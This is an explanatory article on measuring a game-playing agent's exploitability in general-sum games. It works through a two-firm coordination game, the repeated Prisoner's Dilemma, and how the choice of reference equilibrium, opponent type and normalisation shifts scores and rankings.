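# Choosing a Reference Equilibrium When Measuring an Agent's Exploitability

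## What does it mean to lose relative to an equilibrium?

In game theory and game-playing AI research, an agent's exploitability is the amount it loses when an opponent takes advantage of the way it plays. Results against a fixed set of opponents are a poor measure of exploitability because an agent can do well by exploiting those opponents' particular flaws while having serious flaws of its own. For this reason, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) also tests agents against an exact worst-case adversary.

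An agent's loss is measured against a baseline, usually the payoff it would get in an equilibrium, where each player does as well as it can given what the others are doing. In chess or two-player poker, the rules determine that payoff. Many other games have several equilibria that give the same player quite different payoffs, so the agent's loss is undefined until the evaluator picks an equilibrium.

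### Players, payoffs and equilibria

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of a set of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for that player. A player can choose a single action or randomise using a mixed strategy, which gives each action a probability. When players randomise, "payoff" means the average payoff. In a game with many moves, a strategy has to cover every situation the player might face, and AI researchers usually call such a strategy a policy.

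A best response is a strategy that earns a player as much as possible against the strategies the others are using. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise. His theorem does not limit how many equilibria a game can have.

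Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. A win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player who always picks rock loses every round to an opponent who notices and plays paper. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain why game-playing programs must keep their choices hard to predict. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time and average 0.

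### The zero-sum definition

A two-player game is zero-sum if the two payoffs always add up to zero, so that whatever one player gains the other loses. Exploitability belongs to these games by tradition, as Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, notes. The definition is

exploitability of x = v − min over y of u(x, y)

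where x is the agent's strategy, y runs over everything the opponent could do, u is the agent's payoff and v is the value of the game, the payoff the agent gets in equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors v is 0. The player who always picks rock has a worst case of −1 and an exploitability of 1. Someone who picks rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each does worst against paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so this player's exploitability is 1/4. Playing each action a third of the time brings it down to 0.

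*A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2022) gives the same definition with "the payoff in a Nash equilibrium" in place of v. It doesn't need to specify which equilibrium, because every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives the agent the same payoff. The proof compares two equilibria, (x, y) and (x′, y′). Since x is a best response to y, switching to x′ can't help the agent, so u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y). Since y′ is the opponent's best response to x′, and the opponent does best by making u small, u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′). Hence u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y′). Swapping the two equilibria in the argument gives the reverse inequality, so the payoffs are equal.

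Two further facts make v a natural baseline. First, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the agent at least v, because the opponent's equilibrium strategy already pushes the agent's payoff as low as it will go. Second, equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, so the agent's strategy from one equilibrium and the opponent's from another also form an equilibrium. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) concludes from this that in these games one can speak of a single player's "Nash strategy", whereas in general only a combination of strategies can be an equilibrium.

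A player's security value is the highest payoff it can guarantee against any opponent. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that in a two-player zero-sum game, the security value equals the equilibrium payoff. An agent with positive exploitability therefore guarantees itself less than the equilibrium payoff, which it could have secured against any opponent.

A zero-sum game can have many equilibria, and a program that solves the game returns one of them. In *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, Leal (2026) ran six standard solving methods on six small games whose equilibria are all known. One was Kuhn poker, a toy poker game in which the first player's equilibrium strategies differ in how often that player bluffs. A method called R-NaD settled on a bluffing rate of 18%, and another, CFR+, on about 7%. Each method gave the same answer every time Leal reran it, so the difference came from the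 methods themselves.

Leal then played the two strategies against flawed opponents that fold or call too often. In Kuhn poker, the difference in bluffing rate now affected payoffs, by up to 0.0181 per hand, and R-NaD's strategy did at least as well as the other in all 25 comparisons. In the games without hidden cards, the largest gaps were between 0.0032 and 0.0078, and in the two where Leal counted wins, neither strategy was consistently ahead. The gap disappears against an opponent that makes no mistakes, since every equilibrium strategy then earns the value of the game, which is −1/18 in Kuhn poker. The largest gap is about a third the size of that value, enough to matter to someone who expects weak opponents. But exploitability is measured against the strongest possible opponent, so the choice among zero-sum equilibria does not affect it. Leal adds that equilibria can have truly different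 payoffs only in games that are not zero-sum.

### The running game

A game with two options per player is enough to show what happens there. Two firms each decide whether to commit to a shared project (Joint) or carry on alone (Safe). If both commit, each gets 4. If both carry on alone, each gets 3. If only one commits, it gets −2 and the other gets 1. We call this the running game.

| | Other plays Joint | Other plays Safe |
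|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays Joint** | 4, 4 | −2, 1 |
| **Agent plays Safe** | 1, −2 | 3, 3 |

(The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.)

The running game has three equilibria. Both players choosing Joint is one, because a player who switches to Safe alone drops from 4 to 1. Both choosing Safe is another, because a player who switches to Joint alone drops from 3 to −2. In the third, both players randomise. A player will randomise only between actions with the same expected payoff, which here depends on the probability q that the other player chooses Joint. Joint yields 4q − 2(1 − q), or 6q − 2, and Safe yields q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − 2q. These are equal at q = 5/8, where each action yields 1.75. The agent's expected payoffs in the three equilibria are therefore 4, 3 and 1.75.

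To find the security value, suppose the agent plays Joint with probability p. It then averages 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p against an opponent who plays Joint, and −2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 5p against one who plays Safe. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/4, which guarantees the agent an average of 1.75 whatever the other player does. It can't guarantee more, because an opponent who plays Joint with probability 5/8 holds it to an average of exactly 1.75 however it plays.

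The security value equals the mixed equilibrium's payoff here because of a general result. *Competitive Safety Analysis* (Tennenholtz, 2011) considers two-player games with two actions each, in which no action is always at least as good as the other and no two actions tie. It proves that if a player has to randomise to secure as much as possible, the amount it secures equals its payoff in the mixed equilibrium. If the agent's first action yields a and b against the opponent's first and second actions, and its second action yields c and d, both quantities equal (ad − bc)/(a − b − c + d), which is 14/8 in the running game.

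But the strategies that produce the two equal numbers are quite different. Playing Joint with probability 1/4 guarantees 1.75, but playing it with probability 5/8, the agent's part in the mixed equilibrium, earns 1.75 only if the other player also plays its part. Against a player who always chooses Safe, the equilibrium strategy earns −0.125.

### What fails outside zero-sum games

The running game has none of the properties that made the definition reliable for zero-sum games. Its equilibria differ in value, and an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee its equilibrium payoff. Strategies from different equilibria also aren't interchangeable. If one player follows the first equilibrium and plays Joint while the other follows the second and plays Safe, they get −2 and 1 respectively, both less than the 1.75 that each could have guaranteed regardless of what the other did.

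MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, use an even simpler game to make the point about mixing strategies from different equilibria. Two players get 1 each if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If two agents have learned different actions, each by playing with its own kind, both get 0 when they meet, although each is playing an equilibrium strategy. Both equilibria in this game give the same payoffs, but in Battle of the Sexes, or Bach or Stravinsky, they don't. Two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers, so each equilibrium favours one of them. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, expect AI systems to face such games when, for instance, two companies separately train systems to negotiate for them.

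Two players who both insist on equilibrium play can do worse on average than they could have guaranteed themselves, because they may follow different equilibria. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, construct a game with two equilibria, one paying the players 4 and 2 and the other 3 and 5. Each player's security value is 2. If each player tosses a coin to decide which equilibrium to follow, they disagree half the time and get nothing, so each averages only 1.75. (The running game gives the same figure by coincidence.)

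Even when a game has only one equilibrium, playing the equilibrium strategy may not guarantee the equilibrium payoff. Hargreaves Heap and Seven revisit an example that John Harsanyi discussed in 1964, in which the first player's payoff in the only equilibrium is 1.5, the same as that player's security value. The equilibrium strategy gives the first player 0.4 if the opponent deviates in a particular way, while another strategy guarantees 1.5 whatever the opponent does.

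The same problem arises in zero-sum games with more than two players. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) observes that any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a third player who does nothing and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs. Adding this player to the running example makes it zero-sum and leaves its three equilibria unchanged.

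In *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020) report exploitability only for zero-sum games. For general-sum games, where the payoffs need not add up to a constant, they report average payoffs instead. They explain that the equilibria in these games do not all have the same payoffs.

In any game, a player's security value is a lower limit on its payoff in every equilibrium, including whichever one is chosen as the reference. A player who got less could do better by switching to the strategy that guarantees the security value, so its original strategy would not be a best response.

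### The general formula and its two opponents

To carry the zero-sum definition over to other games, keep its shape and leave both parts open:

exploitability = u(e) − f(π)

An agent's equilibrium-relative exploitability is u(e) − f(π). Here u(e) is the agent's payoff at the reference equilibrium e, and f(π) is the floor payoff, which the agent's fixed policy π earns against the opponent that the evaluator assumes. In a two-player zero-sum game, u(e) is the same for every equilibrium, and the formula reduces to the old definition. In the running game, u(e) may be 4, 3 or 1.75, depending on which equilibrium the evaluator chooses.

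Defining the floor payoff requires a second choice, between a hostile opponent and a best-responding one. A hostile opponent minimises the agent's payoff, even if this lowers its own. A best-responding opponent maximises its own payoff against the agent's fixed policy, whether or not this hurts the agent. In a two-player zero-sum game the two are equivalent, because the opponent can gain only what the agent loses. Ganzfried's definition, which takes a minimum over the agent's payoff, therefore gives the same value as the definition from Li and colleagues, which uses a best response.

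In the running game, a hostile opponent and a best-responding opponent give the same agent different scores. If the agent always plays Joint, the hostile opponent plays Safe, accepting 1 instead of 4 to hold the agent to −2. The best-responding opponent plays Joint, and the agent gets 4. If the agent always plays Safe, it gets 1 against the hostile opponent, who has to take −2 to keep it there, and 3 against the best-responding one. The same policy can therefore look reckless or sound depending on which opponent the evaluator has in mind, even before they choose a reference equilibrium. A published score for a general-sum game is hard to interpret unless the type of opponent is reported with it.

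Ismail (2019), in *One for all, all for one*, objects to assuming a hostile opponent because such an opponent must often hurt itself to harm the agent, which people with ordinary aims have no reason to do. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already described this opponent as one who wishes "to inflict a loss rather than to achieve a gain". But a best response depends on what the opponent wants, which an evaluator may not know, while a hostile opponent's behaviour follows from the agent's payoffs alone. Unlike the best-response floor, the hostile floor also holds against any opponent, including one with a stake in the agent's failure that the payoff table leaves out.

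The choice of opponent also determines whether exploitability can be negative. With a hostile opponent it can't, because no policy has a floor above the security value and no equilibrium gives a player less than that value, so u(e) is always at least f(π). With a best-responding opponent it can be far below zero. Ismail describes a game with three actions per player whose unique equilibrium gives each player 5. If the first player commits to an action called Top, the second can choose an outcome that gives both players 100, one that gives the first player 100 and the second 105, or one that gives both nothing. A best-responding opponent chooses the outcome that gives it 105, so the first player gets 100 and its exploitability is 5 − 100 = −95. A hostile opponent would choose the outcome that gives both nothing, so the floor is 0 and the exploitability is 5.

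A negative score of this kind reflects the advantage of committing first to a strategy that the other side can see. Game theorists study such situations as leader-follower, or Stackelberg, games. The advantage vanishes in zero-sum games because, as Milec and colleagues note, the leader gets the same payoff from the best commitment as from the equilibrium strategy. They also mention a convention the measure needs for ties, which is that an opponent indifferent between two best responses picks the one the leader prefers. In the running game, when the agent plays Joint with probability 5/8, both actions give the opponent 1.75, but the agent gets 2.875 if the opponent chooses Joint and −0.125 if it chooses Safe.

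MacQueen and Wright's measure of "vulnerability" comes close to the hostile version of the formula. They take an agent's payoff in some combination of strategies and subtract its payoff when the other players switch to the strategies that are worst for it. The agent's own strategy is the same in both terms, so the benchmark is an outcome the agent was part of, such as the one it reached in training with copies of itself. A reference equilibrium, by contrast, may call for a strategy the agent never plays. MacQueen and Wright also let the evaluator limit the opponents to a chosen set, such as those that similar training could have produced, which gives floors between the two extremes.

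In games with many players, Ganzfried and others also use "exploitability" to describe a whole combination of strategies, which can cause confusion. They compute how much some player could gain by deviating from the combination. Variants take the largest such gain, the sum over players or the average. The result is zero exactly at an equilibrium, so it works well for checking whether a solving program has finished. It requires no reference equilibrium, but it is zero at both-Joint and at both-Safe in the running game, and it doesn't measure what one agent's policy would lose against a new opponent.

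### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

The running game ends after one choice, so it leaves no room for retaliation. The standard test for policies that react to what the other player has done is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so the only equilibrium in a single round is mutual defection. Each player's payoff there is 1, which is also the security value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prison sentences.

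Three strategies cover much of the range of behavior in the repeated game: always cooperate, always defect, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Researchers still use them. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), for example, has language models play ten rounds against each of the three and against a random player, and also pairs the models with one another.

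Repetition changes the set of equilibria only if the end is uncertain. When both players know that there are exactly ten rounds, neither has any future cooperation to lose by defecting in the last one, so both defect there. The same reasoning then applies to the ninth round and each one before it, so every equilibrium results in ten rounds of mutual defection. If instead each round has at least a two-in-three chance of leading to another, two tit-for-tat players are also in equilibrium, and they earn 3 per round. Two players who always defect are still in equilibrium, at 1 per round. The benchmark for the same policy may therefore be 3, 1 or a value in between, depending on which equilibrium is chosen.

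The three strategies have different floors. Always cooperate earns 0 per round against either type of opponent, since defecting both harms it most and earns the opponent the most. Always defect earns 1 against both. Tit-for-tat's payoff depends on the opponent's motive. A hostile opponent always defects, which holds tit-for-tat to about 1 per round in a long match. A patient best-responding opponent cooperates because that maximizes its own payoff, so tit-for-tat earns 3.

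Tit-for-tat also has a reputation for being unbeatable. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (2013) shows that, in a certain class of games, no opponent can ever lead it by more than the largest payoff difference possible in a single round. The Prisoner's Dilemma belongs to that class, and with these payoffs the difference is 5. An opponent gains 5 on tit-for-tat by defecting while it cooperates, but can't do so again without first cooperating while tit-for-tat defects, which cancels the gain. But tit-for-tat can trail its opponent by a little and still lose a lot relative to an equilibrium. In ten rounds against a player who always defects, tit-for-tat earns 9 and its opponent 14. Two players who always defect would have earned 10 each, and two tit-for-tat players 30 each.

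## What changes in an agent's score when the reference changes?

Switching from one reference equilibrium to another changes every agent's score by the same amount. The agents' ranking and the gaps between their scores stay the same, but an agent that looked exploited may now look safe, or the reverse. The derivations and scores in this section are our own unless we name a source.

### Every score moves by the same amount

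Suppose several agents take the same role in the same game. Agent π scores u(e) − f(π) when the reference equilibrium is e. The term u(e) is the payoff a player in that role gets if everyone follows e, so it doesn't depend on π. If the evaluator replaces e with another equilibrium e′, the score changes by

[u(e′) − f(π)] − [u(e) − f(π)] = u(e′) − u(e)

Changing the reference changes every agent's score by the same amount, because the floor payoff cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In the running game, moving the reference from both-Joint to both-Safe lowers every score by 1, and moving it from there to the mixed equilibrium lowers every score by another 1.25.

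The reference also cancels when we compare two agents, so the gap between their scores equals the gap between their floor payoffs. Ranking agents from lowest to highest exploitability gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest floor payoff. Milec and colleagues drop the reference in general-sum games and report only payoffs, which loses no information when comparing strategies.

The same holds for a plain average over several games. If the evaluator lowers the reference in one of ten games from 4 to 3, every agent's average score falls by 0.1. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026), an article on how computer scientists summarise benchmark results, explains that adding a fixed amount to one value moves an arithmetic mean equally, whichever value it is. But all the agents must have played all the games. If one agent skipped the game with the new reference, its average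 stays the same while the others fall.

The agents must also play the same role. The game from Hargreaves Heap and Seven has one equilibrium that pays the players 4 and 2 and another that pays them 3 and 5. If one agent plays the first role and another plays the second, switching the reference from the first equilibrium to the second lowers the first agent's score by 1 and raises the second agent's by 3, so the difference between their scores changes by 4. An evaluator can prevent this by having each agent play both roles equally often.

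Finally, all the agents need the same reference, because references that differ between agents can change their rankings. One such reference is an agent's payoff in its own training, which can serve as the benchmark in MacQueen and Wright's measure of vulnerability. Regret against equilibrium opponents can also change rankings, because changing the equilibrium also changes the opponents.

The cancellation also matters for training. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) estimates exploitability as the average payoff of a pool of adversarial opponents minus a "fair" payoff. For the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the fair payoff is that of mutual cooperation, which is 3 per round with the payoffs used above. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the formula would work equally well with its payoff of 1 per round. If training subtracts a fixed multiple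 of this exploitability from the agent's reward, the choice between 3 and 1 doesn't affect which policy is best, because it changes every policy's total by the same amount. The choice would matter if training penalised only positive exploitability. A policy that lets opponents earn 2 per round would then incur a penalty when the fair payoff is 1 but not when it is 3.

### Splitting the score at the security value

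Let s be the agent's security value. Adding and subtracting it splits the score into two parts:

u(e) − f(π) = [u(e) − s] + [s − f(π)]

We can call u(e) − s the premium, which is how much more the reference equilibrium gives the agent than the agent could have guaranteed itself. The other part, s − f(π), is the shortfall, which depends on the agent. Changing the reference changes only the premium, which is the same for every agent.

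As noted earlier, no equilibrium pays a player less than its security value, so the premium is never negative. In symbols, if σ is a strategy that guarantees the agent s and e₋ is what the other players do in the equilibrium e, then

u(e) ≥ u(σ, e₋) ≥ s

The first inequality is the best-response condition and the second is σ's guarantee, the same two steps that Hargreaves Heap and Seven use.

Against a hostile opponent no floor exceeds s, so the shortfall isn't negative either. The score is therefore at least as large as the premium, and equals it only for a policy that guarantees s. In the running game the premium is 2.25 if the reference is both-Joint, 1.25 if it is both-Safe and 0 if it is the mixed equilibrium. With both-Joint as the reference and a hostile opponent, every policy scores at least 2.25. Training can't remove that part of the score, so it isn't evidence of a flaw in the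 policy.

An agent's score against a best-responding opponent can be negative because its shortfall can be negative. For example, an agent that always plays Joint has a shortfall of −2.25.

*Regret Minimization and Security Strategies*, a chapter of lecture notes on game theory, gives a tighter lower bound on equilibrium payoffs. The bound is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold someone who knows what they are about to do, and it is never below the security value. In two-player games the bound equals the security value if players can randomise, but otherwise the two may differ. In an example from the notes, the row player's first action pays 3, 4 or 5, depending on which of three actions the column player chooses, and the second pays 6, 2 or 1. A row player who must pick a single action can guarantee 3, but one who knew the column player's choice in advance could always get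 at least 4. With the column payoffs in the notes, the game has two equilibria without randomisation, which pay the row player 5 and 6. An agent that can't randomise therefore scores at least 2 against a hostile opponent, whichever of the two is the reference. Part of this score comes from the restriction on the agent, which could guarantee 3.6 if it could choose the first action with probability 0.8.

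In some games the premium is always 0. *Strictly Competitive Games*, from the same set of notes, proves this for two-player games in which any outcome that is better for one player is worse for the other. Zero-sum games are the standard case, but doubling one player's payoffs in a zero-sum game leaves it strictly competitive even though the payoffs no longer add up to zero. The premium can also be 0 when the players have some interests in common. In Harsanyi's example, described earlier, the first player's equilibrium strategy scores 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 against a hostile opponent, and all of that is shortfall.

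A shortfall is stronger evidence against a policy than a premium, because the agent could have avoided the shortfall without the other side's help. *Profit is the Red Team* (2026) looks for such losses by pairing a fixed target agent with attackers that a search procedure has optimised for their own profit. In one bargaining game, the two sides share a surplus of 40 if the target accepts the offer, and the target gets 0 if it rejects. The attackers often got targets to accept deals that were worse than refusing. A target that accepts a deal worth −5 to it has a shortfall of 5 whatever the reference. If the reference is an equilibrium in which the target rejects anything less than an even split, the target's reference payoff is 20 and its score is 25. The other 20 points reflect the evaluator's view of what the target should have been able to bargain for.

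The premium also depends on parts of the payoffs that don't affect anyone's choices. Suppose the agent in the running game receives an extra 6 whenever the other firm plays Safe. It gets this bonus whatever it does, so its best responses and the three equilibria stay the same. Hargreaves Heap and Seven call such games strategically equivalent. They prove that, for any equilibrium, there is an equivalent game in which each player can guarantee its payoff at that equilibrium. With the bonus, the agent can guarantee its both-Joint payoff of 4, because Joint now gives it 4 whatever the other firm does. Its security value therefore rises from 1.75 to 4, and the premium falls from 2.25 to 0.

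With both-Joint as the reference and a hostile opponent, an agent that always plays Joint scores 6 in the original game and 0 in the new one. An agent that always plays Safe scores 3 in both. The agents' ranking reverses, which no change of reference could cause. An evaluator who infers payoffs from how people play can't tell the two games apart, so ranking agents by exploitability requires independent evidence of what each outcome is worth to the agent.

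### Three agents in the running game

The table gives the scores of three agents in the original running game. The first always plays Joint and the second always plays Safe. The third uses the security mix, playing Joint a quarter of the time, which guarantees it 1.75.

| Opponent | Agent | Floor payoff | Score if reference is both-Joint (4) | Score if reference is both-Safe (3) | Score if reference is mixed (1.75) |
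|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Always Joint | −2 | 6 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Hostile | Always Safe | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Hostile | Security mix | 1.75 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Best-responding | Always Joint | 4 | 0 | −1 | −2.25 |
| Best-responding | Always Safe | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1.25 |
| Best-responding | Security mix | 1.75 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 0 |

For each type of opponent, the order of the agents and the gaps between their scores are the same in all three columns. Changing the type of opponent reverses the order. Always Joint is the most exploitable of the three against a hostile opponent and the least exploitable against a best-responding one.

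If we call an agent exploited when its score is above zero, the verdict can depend on the reference. Against hostile opponents, always Joint and always Safe are exploited in every column, but the security mix is exploited only relative to the equilibria in which the firms coordinate, where it loses 2.25 or 1.25. It loses nothing relative to the mixed equilibrium. Its play and payoff are the same in all three cases. Its score falls to zero because the evaluator no longer counts the premium, which the agent had no way of securing.

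Against best-responding opponents, whether always Safe counts as exploited also depends on the reference. It falls 1 short of both-Joint, so it counts as exploited under that reference. Under both-Safe it scores 0 because it is playing its part in the equilibrium, and it beats the mixed equilibrium by 1.25. Always Joint never counts as exploited here, but its score ranges from matching the reference to beating it by 2.25. The security mix again falls short of both-Joint and both-Safe and matches the mixed equilibrium.

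A score of zero therefore means something different than it does in zero-sum games. Ganzfried notes that a strategy in a two-player zero-sum game has zero exploitability exactly when it is an equilibrium strategy. In the running game, with a hostile opponent and the mixed equilibrium as the reference, the security mix scores 0 although it isn't part of any equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium strategy, whose floor is −0.125, scores 1.875.

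A positive score does not mean that an opponent profited. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (Fujii, 2023) defines zero-sum exploitability as the opponent's best-response payoff minus its equilibrium payoff. In a zero-sum game this equals the agent's loss, but the two measures differ in the running game with both-Joint as the reference. A best-responding opponent earns 4 against always Joint, 3 against always Safe and 2.5 against the security mix. Relative to its reference payoff of 4, it gains 0, −1 and −1.5, while the agents lose 0, 1 and 2.25. Measuring the opponent's gain would therefore rank the three agents in the opposite order. The opponent never earns more than its reference payoff, and always Safe and the security mix lose because the firms fail to coordinate on Joint.

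Whether an agent passes a fixed threshold also depends on the reference. Suppose an agent passes if it loses no more than 1, relative to the reference, against a hostile opponent. All three agents fail if the reference is both-Joint or both-Safe, but always Safe and the security mix pass if it is the mixed equilibrium. A developer who chooses the reference after seeing the results can often choose whether the agent passes.

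The ratio between two agents' scores also depends on the reference. Against a hostile opponent, always Joint is twice as exploitable as always Safe if the reference is both-Joint (6 against 3), two and a half times if it is both-Safe, and five times if it is the mixed equilibrium. The difference is 3 points in each case. Readers therefore need to know the reference to interpret a claim that a new training method has "halved exploitability", but not to interpret a claim that it has raised the floor payoff by 3.

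### Normalised scores can change the ranking

Evaluators who test agents in many games often rescale the scores so that games with large payoffs don't dominate the average. A natural way to do this is to divide each loss by the reference payoff, which gives the proportion of the equilibrium payoff that the agent lost. This preserves the agents' ranking in a single game with a positive reference, but may change it when scores are averaged over several games.

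Two agents, P and Q, each face a best-responding opponent. In the running game, P plays Joint with probability 0.2. The opponent's best response is Safe, so P earns 3 − 5 × 0.2 = 2. Q always plays Safe and earns 3. In a second game, where the reference payoff is 5, suppose P earns 4 and Q earns 2.5.

| Agent | Running game, reference 4 | Running game, reference 3 | Second game, reference 5 | Average with reference 4 | Average with reference 3 |
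|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.267 |
| Q | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

(Each entry is the proportion of the reference payoff that the agent loses.)

P has a lower average loss than Q when the running game's reference is both-Joint but a higher one when it is both-Safe, although neither agent's play changes. Without the division, P's average loss would be 0.25 lower than Q's with either reference (1.5 against 1.75 with both-Joint, and 1 against 1.25 with both-Safe).

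The ranking changes because dividing a game's points by its reference also sets how much that game counts. Q earns 1 point more than P in the running game, which is worth 0.25 when the reference is 4 and 0.333 when it is 3. P earns 1.5 points more than Q in the second game, which is worth 0.3 in both cases. Q therefore overtakes P when the running game's reference falls below 10/3.

Computer scientists met this problem when they compared the speed of machines. *How not to lie with statistics*, published in 1986, warned that arithmetic means of normalised benchmark results lead to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean. (The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product.) Nematallah agrees that the choice of baseline can distort rankings based on arithmetic means, and explains that it doesn't affect rankings based on geometric means. The baselines factor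 out of the product, so changing one multiplies every machine's mean by the same number.

To try this on P and Q, we take the geometric mean of the shares of the reference payoff that each agent keeps. With a reference of 4, P keeps 0.5 and 0.8, for a mean of 0.632, and Q keeps 0.75 and 0.5, for a mean of 0.612. With a reference of 3, the means are 0.730 for P and 0.707 for Q. P is ahead by about 3% in both cases.

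But the remedy works less well for games than for computers, because running times are always positive and have a true zero. Payoffs can be negative, like the −2 that always Joint earns against a hostile opponent, and a geometric mean of such numbers has no sensible interpretation. The zero of a payoff scale is also usually arbitrary. If we subtract 1 from every payoff in the running game, the players face the same decisions, but P's floor becomes 1 and Q's becomes 2. The geometric mean then puts Q ahead for every positive reference. Differences between payoffs avoid this problem because the subtracted amount cancels.

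Another approach is to rescale each game between two reference points, one that counts as 0 and one that counts as 1. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for six language models playing four social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by not cooperating but all do better if everyone cooperates. It sets 0 at the payoff when everyone defects and 1 at the payoff when everyone cooperates. It measures average payoffs against the other models rather than floors, on the grounds that performance in general-sum games is always relative to some population of agents, but it still has to choose a zero point. When the games had no added mechanism to support cooperation, the models averaged 0.072. That is slightly above universal defection, the equilibrium outcome in these games, and 0.928 below universal cooperation.

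Rescaling payoffs between two reference points removes the effect of each game's arbitrary zero, but the distance between the points still determines how much each game counts. In the public goods game that Tewolde and colleagues use, universal defection gives a payoff of 1 and universal cooperation gives 1.5. In their trust game, the two payoffs are 4 and 10. One extra point of payoff therefore raises an agent's rescaled score by 2 in the public goods game and by 1/6 in the trust game, a twelvefold difference. An evaluator may want this weighting if the units of the two games are unrelated, but moving either reference point changes it.

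Changing the reference can also reverse the ranking of P and Q. Suppose the security value in the second game is 2, and scores are scaled so that the security value counts as 0 and the reference equilibrium as 1. Higher scores are better. P averages 0.389 and Q 0.361 when the running game's reference is both-Joint, but P averages 0.433 and Q 0.583 when it is both-Safe.

Some benchmarks also cut off extreme scores. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well language-model agents tune the settings of machine-learning programs, rescales each result between a baseline and an anchor, then limits it to the range from −1 to 1. The limit is meant to reduce the influence of tasks in which the baseline and the anchor are so close that a small difference in performance would produce a very large score. However, it also gives every result beyond the anchor the same score. Tewolde and colleagues leave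 such values in. When players could sign contracts that paid them for cooperating, one version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.138 and another 1.055. Limiting these averages to 1 would have hidden the difference between them.

Setting negative exploitability scores to zero, on the view that an agent that beats the reference is "not exploited", can make rankings depend on the reference even without rescaling. Suppose one agent always plays Joint in the running game and earns 4.5 in the second game, while another always plays Safe in the running game and earns 5 in the second. Both face best-responding opponents, and the second game's reference is again 5. With both-Joint as the running game's reference, their average losses are 0.25 and 0.5, so the agent that plays Joint is ahead. With both-Safe as the reference, that agent scores −1 in the running game, which the cutoff changes to 0. Its average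 loss stays at 0.25 while the other agent's falls to 0, so the ranking reverses. Without the cutoff, the averages would be −0.25 and 0, and the agent that plays Joint would still be ahead by 0.25.

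## What if the reference is the equilibrium with the highest welfare?

An evaluator can choose the equilibrium that is best for the players as a group as the reference. In the running game, this is both-Joint. When the players prefer different equilibria, the evaluator needs a welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes by combining all the players' payoffs. Different welfare functions can select different equilibria.

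### Lost cooperation as a loss

The main argument for the highest-welfare reference is that it counts missed cooperation as a loss. In the running game, the agent that always plays Safe scores 1 against a best-responding opponent when the reference is both-Joint. With both-Safe as the reference, it scores 0, which does not show that both firms could have had more.

Clifton and Riché argue in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* that developers should aim for the equilibrium with the highest welfare. They consider several principals (people or companies) who each deploy a learning agent. Ideally, the agents' learning algorithms form an equilibrium, so that no principal gains by deploying a different one, and the resulting payoffs maximise a welfare function. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* compares an equilibrium to a self-enforcing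 contract, since each agent wants to play its part if it expects the others to play theirs. If developers share this goal, a score relative to the highest-welfare equilibrium measures how far an agent falls short of the goal.

Clifton and Riché also describe agents that could reach the goal. Each agent divides time into blocks. In a normal block, it learns and then follows a policy that maximises the welfare function. If the other agent deviated from the scheme in the previous block, it instead punishes that agent by learning and following a policy that holds its payoff down. Under some technical assumptions, and if each agent can verify whether the other is following the scheme, two such agents are in equilibrium and converge to an outcome that maximises welfare at least locally. The proof requires each agent to do worse under punishment than at the welfare-optimal outcome, because otherwise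 punishment would not deter it from deviating.

The main argument against this reference is that an agent can score as exploited when nobody gained at its expense, as always Safe does in the running game. Something similar happened when Clifton and Riché tested their agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation pays −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Two of the agents learned to cooperate, but when one met a naive learner that defected, it punished the defections and the pair ended in mutual defection. Both players got 1 less per round than under mutual cooperation, so neither profited, and the agent that punished was working as designed.

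Developers need to tell the two problems apart because they need different fixes. An agent that opponents take advantage of should give way less easily, while one that misses out on cooperation should take more risks for it. In the running game, that means playing Joint and accepting a lower minimum payoff against a hostile opponent. Reporting the opponent's payoff next to the agent's score would show which problem the agent has.

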